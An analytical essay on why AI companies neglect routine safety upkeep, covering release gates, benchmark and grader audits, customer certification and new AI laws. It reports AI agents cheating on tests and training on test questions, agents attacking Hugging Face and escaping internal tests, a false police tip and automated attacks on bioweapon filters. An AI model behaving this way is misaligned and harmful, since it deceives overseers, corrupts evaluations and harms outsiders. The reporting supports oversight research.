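A release gate is a condition that a company must meet before it launches or trains a model. It gives the people with the most to gain from the launch a reason to get safety work finished. Its weakness is that the people who set the condition can also waive it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, described the temptation in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*: "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning".

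Companies can also change a safety requirement before it applies to them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current one defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. The main list of changes didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, although a linked document did.

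Two companies delayed their own training in 2026. One of them, OpenAI, paused training for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until stronger controls were in place, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "incurred great cost" and reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model might reach the highest risk category for hacking.

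Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January after raising the safety standards it must meet before training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The chief executive has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

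These delays show that a company will sometimes give up a lot to meet its own conditions. But both companies made their decisions under intense public attention, and each judges for itself when it has done enough. Public attention does not help enforce a gate that depends on a broken grader nobody outside the company has heard of.

Waivers are the usual answer to the deadline problem. Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, so a team can't quietly excuse itself. But NASA's waivers were also formal and signed, and each accepted exception made the next one easier to accept. If a waiver expired after one release and the company had to justify it again for the next, the exception would at least not become the standard by default.

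### Dedicated teams and rotations

A dedicated upkeep team doesn't have to choose between repairs and launches. The objection to having one is that everyone else stops caring about upkeep. Google's handbook warns that if one group is too willing to take on toil, developers have an incentive to give it more, and other teams start to expect the same service.

Error budgets are a partial answer, because a team whose own code or procedures used up the budget has to work on reliability. Under Thurgood's policy, the team can keep building new features if another team's service caused the outage and the other team has frozen its own releases.

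Companies can also rotate product engineers into upkeep temporarily, so that they return knowing what breaks. If a rotation ends on a fixed date, engineers can wait it out. When Anthropic reassigned engineers in the spring, it used exit criteria, which release a team only when it has finished. Engineers who want to return to product work then have a reason to do the upkeep. However, criteria cover only what people remember to include, and Anthropic's left out evaluations. At the end of November, the company began moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects. Its standards had risen since the spring, but two large reassignments in eight months also suggest that normal staffing was not keeping up.

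### Reviews and promotions

The most direct way to help an engineer who gets no credit for safety work is to change what managers count. Microsoft did this for security in general rather than for AI safety tests specifically. In the summer of 2024 it told employees to add security to the priorities they discuss in their performance reviews, which take place two or three times a year. Reviews affect bonuses, but GeekWire reports that the company wouldn't say how much the change could affect pay. Microsoft later said that every employee had a security priority tied directly to reviews.

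The published evidence is limited. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. That period starts months before the change to reviews, and the figure measures attitudes rather than repairs. Microsoft had also run a wider security programme since 2023, so even a fall in security flaws would be hard to attribute to the reviews.

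If reviews count repairs, people will produce repairs that are easy to count. An engineer could split one fix into five, or patch the symptom. Luo and colleagues show how a patch can look successful and fail. In their case studies, blocking the way an agent had cheated was not enough, because the same hidden information remained within reach by another path. They therefore accept a repair only after four checks:

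- the recorded cheating attempt no longer earns a pass
- the known correct solution still does
- agents make fresh attempts at the repaired task
- the same judges review any new passes for cheating

A company could give credit only for repairs that survive such a retest. This would be harder to game than a count of closed reports, and the engineer could show a promotion committee a test that a cheating agent used to pass and now fails.

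### Can AI agents do the upkeep?

These measures all work best on gaps that somebody has already noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company's account gave no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the summer's break-ins. AI agents could help find unnoticed gaps by reducing the work of looking for them.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models compare the instructions, model answer, grading script and settings of 50 bioinformatics tasks. The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 problems that human experts had identified independently, while the best single model found 13. The models also found a problem the experts had missed, where the official solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never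 mentioned.

Safety tests seem to need this most. In the audit of 168 benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, 42.2% of the tasks in safety and alignment benchmarks had major problems, the highest share of any field and three times the share in coding. Grading caused about half of the safety problems, partly because many of these tests rely on an AI judge. When people checked 56 of the audit's major findings, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. Those 56 came from 12 leading benchmarks, so the accuracy could differ for safety tests.

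An agent can also prove a fault by demonstrating it. In *Veritas* (2026), one agent reads a grader's code and writes answers designed to expose its mistakes, and another tries to refute the findings. Running such answers showed that 27 of 82 graders in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In the DeepSWE benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to an official fix with one piece missing.

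Agents sometimes find errors in data without being asked. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents in two separate experiments flagged the same wrong label in a dataset of Quran recitations, and a person later confirmed the error. Agents can also test safeguards. Anthropic's automated system attacked the filters that block help with biological weapons and matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. This took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

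### Acting on what the agents find

An agent that notices the official solution dropping two samples can't tell whether the author forgot to mention this or made a mistake. Someone who knows the subject has to decide. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 findings that didn't match the experts' list. That left five groups of likely faults, each of which an expert still has to settle.

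Repairs also fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an AI audit of a training set in which the researchers removed 404 tasks at the repair stage. For 31 of them, no repair could be written, and most of the others failed the checks afterwards. Deleting a bad task is fine in a large training set, but not when it is a company's only test for a particular danger.

Volunteers who maintain free software are already struggling with the volume of reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that they reject 23.5% of AI-generated bug demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of others. They also give less attention to reports of AI-discovered bugs. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and only one survived the maintainers' review. Yet the maintainers had also fixed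 more than 100 faults that AI tools had found, so they had good reason to keep reading the reports.

Large companies may cope better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied a group of mostly large American technology firms that got early access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Compared with Chinese firms that had no access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is the best evidence that human repair work need not become the bottleneck. But the data cover only disclosed flaws, so they could miss a backlog. Anthropic said that most of the 10,000 or more serious flaws its partners found in the first month were still undisclosed. Firms also have much less reason to fix a safety test that outsiders never see than a security flaw that attackers could use.

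Making repairs easier would still reduce the incentive problem. In the invented example, halving the effort of the repair still left the engineer without credit. But if an agent did nearly all the work and the engineer only spent an hour approving it, the missing credit would matter much less.

### Who checks the AI checkers?

An AI auditor can repeat what other agents tell it. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor reviewed work by a chain of other agents. It blamed an agent in 62.6% of the cases with no defect where an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that auditors can also become too forgiving, but it tested three fairly small models, so the effect may not hold for the strongest ones.

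AI agents also create upkeep. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents on improving AI models through further training. An AI judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, often because an agent had trained a model on the test questions.

Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team separately classified 39 successful attempts as honest, cheating, or unearned for some other reason, and they disagreed on eight. The AI judges agreed with them on all of the other 31. That is encouraging, but those were probably the easy cases.

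Companies can test their automated checks by planting known faults, running deliberately wrong answers through a repaired grader, and having people reread a sample of the warnings an AI auditor dismissed. This takes far less time than auditing everything by hand. Wang and colleagues, for example, had people review 56 of more than 14,000 major issues. But the AI auditor is usually right to dismiss a warning, and rereading dismissed warnings is the kind of work that goes undone unless somebody's job or release date depends on it.

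## Do customers make companies do this work?

A sale can depend on routine safety work. Before a large company or government agency buys an AI system, its security staff usually send the seller a questionnaire. The salesperson forwards it to the seller's compliance team, who ask the engineers for answers and sometimes for records. If the buyer wants to know when the company last checked its safety tests, and nobody has checked them, the sale is delayed. The salesperson then has a reason to press for the check, and the engineer who does it can tell a promotion committee which contract it helped to win.

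In the invented example, leaving the test broken cost the company an expected $40,000 a year, so it would not spend $60,000 on the repair. Suppose a customer who brings in $500,000 of profit a year now wants proof that the test works, and there is a 10% chance that the customer will leave without it. This adds $50,000 to the expected yearly loss, bringing it to $90,000, so the repair is worth the money. Any chance above 4% would be enough. If the $500,000 is instead revenue, and the company keeps 40% of it after costs, the added loss is only $20,000 and the company just breaks even on the repair.

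The calculation also assumes that the customer will accept only a repair. If the customer accepts a certificate that the company can get while the test is still broken, the extra $50,000 disappears and the company has no more reason to repair the test than it had before.

### Why careful sellers may earn no more

The economist George Akerlof described the basic obstacle in 1970, using second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers don't, so they offer an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. Upkeep in an AI company is at least as hard for a buyer to see. Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for a service with well-maintained safety tests and $80 for one with neglected tests, and the upkeep costs the seller $10. If half the sellers are careful but buyers can't tell which, buyers offer everyone $90. After paying for upkeep, a careful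 seller has $80 left and a careless one has $90, so careful sellers have a reason to stop the upkeep. Once buyers expect this, the price falls to $80. If buyers had proof they trusted, a careful seller could charge $100 and have $90 left, while a careless one would have $80.

Akerlof thought brand names could help, because buyers can punish a brand that disappoints them. But buyers have to find out first, and a company could leave its safety test broken for ten years and probably never have an incident. One of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees described much the same problem with companies that compete to look responsible: "There's no one who can call you out on saying that's not enough".

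### What each kind of proof shows

Buyers can ask for several kinds of proof, and few of them show that anyone is still doing the work.

| What the buyer asks for | What the seller provides | Evidence that upkeep continues? |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Its own answers about its procedures | No |
| Contract clause | Whatever the clause specifies | Only if the clause asks for dated results |
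| Right to audit | Records and access on request | Yes, if the buyer uses the right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An AI management system that passes yearly audits | Partly: the auditor looks at the process, not at whether the tests work |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Controls that worked over a period of months | Yes, but mainly for data security |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Written controls, and an agent that passes outside tests every three months | Yes for the agent's behaviour, no for the seller's own tests |

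ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can check that a company has a procedure for reviewing its evaluations and follows it, but doesn't rerun the graders. An anonymous State of AI web page puts the first-year cost of certification at $85,000–150,000 for a company of 50–200 people, and each yearly audit after that at $8,000–15,000, with a full renewal every three years. These rough figures come from a weak source, but they suggest that the yearly audits are much lighter than the original one.

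SOC 2 is an American accountants' report on a service company's controls. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over 6–12 months, according to *What is AIUC-1?*, a glossary entry by the software seller Fini. That makes it evidence of continued work. However, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover the risks specific to AI agents.

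AIUC-1 does cover them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial body in July 2026, sets out the requirements. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for problems such as harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the certificate lasts 12 months and depends on these tests. But the only requirement for dealing with failures is a written plan with named owners.

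AIUC-1 puts little pressure on the developer of the underlying model. A business that builds its agent on someone else's model has to check how the developer handles data, security and compliance, but the requirement doesn't cover whether the developer maintains its safety tests. In the invented example, the agent could pass every outside test while the developer's own test stayed broken.

Customers could require more in their contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes guidance for both buyers and sellers. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* mostly tells auditors to check paperwork, such as whether a policy exists, who signed it and when it was last reviewed. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* is more useful for known gaps, because it includes a control that calls for a plan to fix whatever an audit found and regular reports on progress.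 A buyer who wrote this control into a contract would give the seller a reason to finish fixing the faults an auditor had found, but not any others that staff knew about.

### What buyers demand

A powerful buyer can make its suppliers do some of this work, as Microsoft does. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) applies to suppliers of AI systems, including large language models. Each year a supplier has 90 days to declare that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, and AI suppliers also need a letter from an independent assessor or an ISO 42001 certificate. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status turns "Red" and Microsoft can't place new orders covered by the rules. The assessor's letter can't list any unresolved failures, so a supplier has to fix them before it can sell. A supplier can also turn Red for ignoring Microsoft's questions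 about a data incident, which gives it a reason to keep an incident log.

In March 2026, Microsoft dropped a rule requiring suppliers to attack their own AI systems before launch and fix the weaknesses they found, according to *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide from the audit firm Schellman. The same version of the rules required independent checks of companies that run AI systems as well as those that develop them, so more suppliers have to prove that they follow the rules.

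Surveys suggest that buyers don't fully trust the proof they get. SC Media's *UK cybersecurity managers question speed-focused certification programs* (2026) reports research by IO, a compliance company, in which 87% of British cybersecurity managers doubted the credibility of certification programmes that put speed first. About a fifth thought a certificate could become obsolete soon after the audit, and 31% considered continuous monitoring the strongest sign that a company's compliance would hold up. IO has an interest in these answers, and a manager who doubts a certificate may still accept it.

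Sellers of compliance services believe that buyers care. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes a compliance company that hired billboards and a truck with a screen during New York's Tech Week to warn AI start-ups that they were losing deals for lack of a SOC 2 report. We can't infer from an advertising campaign how many deals they lost.

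Unlike most buyers, governments are supposed to care about people outside the contract. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it during use. This should produce continuing evidence about how a system behaves inside an agency, but the agency sees the seller's internal tests only if it negotiates access to them.

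### Does demand change what companies do?

Some evidence suggests that they do. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams became more willing to invest in responsible AI once customers showed a concrete interest. Two of these studies, from 2024 and 2025, concern explainability, which means making a model's outputs understandable to people. Interviewees said this work gained support when colleagues could see that customers wanted it. In another study, practitioners in Germany named client demands as one source of their companies' formal explainability requirements.

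General arguments about profit seem to work less well than a specific request from a named customer, which is harder to satisfy superficially. Practitioners in many of the studies thought that managers who were told responsible AI would eventually pay off were more likely to comply on the surface than to make real changes.

Thirteen of the 16 people Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed also mentioned customers as a motive, and the motive seemed stronger in healthcare and finance, where losing trust does a lot of damage. All of this evidence comes from interviews, so it shows only what staff believe moved their managers. Explainability is also an easier case than upkeep, because customers can judge whether an explanation helps. Customer demand will probably do less to keep graders maintained unless buyers specifically ask for test records.

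### Buyers who want something else

Other customers can give a company a reason not to do this work. Suppose repairing the test in the invented example would delay a release, and a second customer with an equally valuable contract wants that release on time. If the delay creates a 10% chance of losing this customer, the cost of the repair rises from $60,000 to $110,000. The company leaves the test broken because the repair would save only $90,000.

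Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, warns that purchasing teams may prefer a fast certificate to a rigorous one. They are in much the same position as the engineer, because the purchasing manager gets credit for completing the deal and a colleague in another department will deal with any later failure.

The Pentagon is the clearest example of a buyer wanting fewer restrictions. In February 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. The dispute was about permitted uses, not test repair, but it showed AI companies that a safety commitment can lose them a large customer.

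### Certificates from competing auditors

A certificate solves the lemons problem only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. The company being certified usually chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, so lenient auditors may win more of it.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the compliance start-up Delve of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved its reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* repeats the allegations that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that all 259 Type II reports recorded no security incidents. Delve disputes some of the claims.

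The 259 clean records are suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often small companies have incidents. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident during the period, all 259 would have clean records about 7% of the time. With a 5% chance each, the probability would be less than 1 in 500,000. Buyers encourage such reports when they treat an empty incident record as good news. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be legally liable.

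AIUC-1 has a different conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified unsafe agents. The company seeking certification also chooses which agent to submit, so the certificate may not cover the one a customer uses.

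Still, the process can get gaps fixed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a company close its gaps before testing the agent. A company that wants the certificate therefore has a reason to make repairs it has been putting off, at least those on AIUC's list.

### People with no contract to withhold

An ordinary user can't send OpenAI a questionnaire or ask to inspect its records. It would take about 2,100 people paying $20 a month to match one $500,000 contract over a year, and they would all have to know about the same broken test. Consumers do sometimes act together. Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees mentioned boycotts that had changed companies' priorities, and the researchers point to Signal, a messaging service that attracts people who want privacy. But unlike test repair, privacy is a feature that a company can advertise to consumers.

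Buyers have even less reason to ask about harm to strangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and could have done so even if it was not a customer. The Philadelphia police received a false tip from a test they had not bought. In the invented example, $48 million of the harm falls on people other than the company. A customer will demand proof about the part that could fall on the customer, and has little reason to ask if that part is small.

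AIUC-1's requirements follow this pattern. A company must have outsiders test every three months for invented facts and answers outside the agent's purpose, failures that mostly hurt the customer. It must "implement or document" its guardrails against misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, so documentation can be enough. The victims of such an attack would mostly be people who never signed a contract with the company.

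## What do regulators change?

People who never signed a contract with an AI company have to rely on the law. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws can require a company to publish a policy explaining how it manages dangerous abilities, to report events such as a model escaping from a test, or to keep its evaluations in working order. These duties are separate, so a company could fully meet the first two while its most important safety test stayed broken.

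### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four further duties for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk": evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

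These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments have postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

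Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice. If a company follows the code, regulators presume it is obeying the law, which saves it paperwork. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, comes closest to a legal duty of upkeep. Developers promise to assess each model fully before release, using evaluations that are at least state of the art. An appendix requires these evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible. They also promise lighter tests at set points in a model's life, for example after a certain amount of further training, but these tests don't have to meet the same standard. At least once a year, developers must check whether they followed their own safety framework, list any failures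 and plan how to avoid more. A near miss can trigger this check early, which gives a company a reason to record near misses.

These commitments do not explicitly require developers to recheck old graders. A test with a broken grader is hardly state of the art, but someone has to notice the fault first. A developer may also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that it considers still appropriate, so an outdated test could stay in use for several releases.

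The code is stricter about incidents. It requires a first report within 2 to 15 days (depending on severity), an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The reports must cover the root cause and the corrective action. Because someone outside the company expects these reports, the company has a reason to finish an investigation that might otherwise stop halfway.

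The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

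The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Reporting rules can't reveal incidents that companies haven't noticed, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

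Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. So far it has sent only requests for information. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts some research, and the models escaped during internal testing, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If they are wrong, the law will have much less effect on test environments, where a lot of upkeep happens.

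### California, New York and Illinois

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the law's requirements. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger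 developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same size thresholds as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 in the most urgent cases. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with a new state office, and that a university research centre will help review their frameworks. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

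Both states define an incident narrowly. California's definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), loss of control that injures or kills somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. New York sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify, and Anthropic's break-ins probably would not either, unless deception was involved. California's deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law does not define the word. A company that seldom reads its transcripts will discover few incidents and so have few deadlines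 to meet.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, differs from both of these laws by requiring independent audits of whether companies comply. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), California's legislators included outside audits in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, and left them out of SB 53.

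In September 2026, California passed two laws regulating AI auditors. Companies still don't have to hire one, but an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would compromise their judgement. These rules would help with the conflicts of interest around private certificates. Registration becomes compulsory only in 2029, though the governor has ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The same order raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the leading companies.

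### Laws on training data

California's AB 2013 is a counterpart to the EU's summary of training content. Since January 2026 it has required developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). To comply, a company must at least know roughly where its data came from, so the rules give it a reason to keep some records.

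They reward auditing much less. A company can describe its sources accurately without opening the files. LAION, for example, could have truthfully described its dataset as links to images on the public web, with their captions, without knowing that some of the links led to abuse images. Since 2 December 2026, a different EU rule has given developers a more direct reason to inspect their data by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. But an audit alone won't ensure compliance, since a model can learn to make such images from legal ones.

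### The companies' own pledge

The US federal government has mostly tried to prevent new rules. An executive order in December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, though it hasn't stopped California or New York. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

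- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed

The White House safety pact is the only one of these documents that directly addresses known gaps in general. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is also the weakest, since it has no penalties and companies need not publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

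Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the approach, arguing that companies and government can adapt a pledge as the technology changes and that the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The argument about flexibility is good, because a law that named particular tests could keep companies maintaining them long after they stopped being useful. The argument about punishment is less convincing, because to prove that a company had broken this promise, the commission would need to know about a problem that the company had found and not fixed, and outsiders would not normally know.

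The table compares how these rules apply to routine safety work.

| Rule | Publish or file a policy | Report an event | Keep evaluations in working order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Yes | Within 2–15 days | Partly, through standards for testing and a yearly check of the framework |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No explicit duty |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Within 72 hours | No explicit duty |
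| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through audits of compliance |
| California AB 2013 | Information about training data only | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | Yes, but without penalties |

### What a fine does to the example

In the invented example, leaving the test broken costs the company an expected $40,000 a year, and the repair costs $60,000. Suppose the law now allows a regulator to fine the company $1 million for a safety test that doesn't work, and the company expects a 3% chance of being fined each year. The expected fine is $30,000, which raises the expected loss to $70,000, more than the cost of the repair. Any chance above 2% would be enough to justify the repair.

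The chance of a fine depends on how often inspectors come and how much they check. If an inspector visits every year and rechecks six of the company's 200 safety tests at random, the chance of finding this fault is 3% a year. If the inspector comes only every third year, the chance falls to 1% a year. The expected fine is then $10,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and the test stays broken. The regulator could make up for the rarer visits by raising the fine above $2 million.

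Inspectors are better at catching general neglect. If 20 of the 200 tests were broken, a random sample of six would include at least one about 47% of the time.

Europe's maximum fines are far above $2 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the 3% maximum is $600 million, and a 1 in 30,000 yearly chance of that fine would justify the repair. But a regulator would not impose the maximum for one bad grader, since the Act bases fines on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

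The existing American laws fit the example poorly because they don't directly penalise a broken test. California can fine a large developer for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow its own framework. If the company's framework promised to keep its tests valid, leaving one broken could therefore be a violation, but the company can reduce that risk by promising less. The incident in the example would do $50 million of damage, a twentieth of New York's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

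A fine for failing to report an incident doesn't make the repair more attractive, because the company can avoid the fine by reporting. Having to disclose the incident might. If disclosure would cost the company an extra $1 million in lost business, the 2% yearly chance of an incident adds $20,000 to the expected yearly loss, and the company just breaks even on the repair.

Rare inspections can be less of a problem if staff report the gaps they know about, because a regulator may not need to find those gaps by sampling. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous channel inside the company. The AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about missing monitoring could use such a channel. An engineer who knows of one faulty grader probably wouldn't, since it is hard to show that a single grader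 creates a catastrophic risk.

### Do inspections change anything?

The best evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. California's workplace safety regulator selected some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs by 26%. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

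Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the maintenance figures from Du Pont. The study measured injuries, so it is only indirect evidence of more upkeep. It also measured the effect of an inspection visit rather than the threat of inspection and fines, which both groups faced equally. The company in the example repairs its test because of that threat.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the press releases that the US workplace safety agency began issuing in 2009 about employers with large fines. Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. One press release improved compliance at other nearby workplaces in the same industry by the same amount as 210 extra inspections would have. AI companies watch one another at least as closely. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging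 Face, although no regulator had fined anyone. A well-publicised fine for a neglected test might therefore lead several companies to check their own tests.

A factory inspector can often see that a machine has no guard, but finding a faulty grader in an AI company can take an expert hours. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have the heaviest duties. A team of 36 could give each of them some attention. But the same experts warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's size threshold within a few years, which would make inspections much rarer.

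Nobody seems to have measured how the new AI laws affect routine safety work. Senator Scott Wiener, who proposed SB 53, said in February that it was too early to judge. Researchers may struggle to measure the effects even later, because each law starts covering its handful of companies on the same day, leaving no similar companies for comparison. The New York and Illinois laws also start on the same date, so their effects will be hard to separate. Regulators could solve part of this problem by choosing at random which tests or developers to inspect first, as California did with workplaces.

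### Using rules that are still on the way

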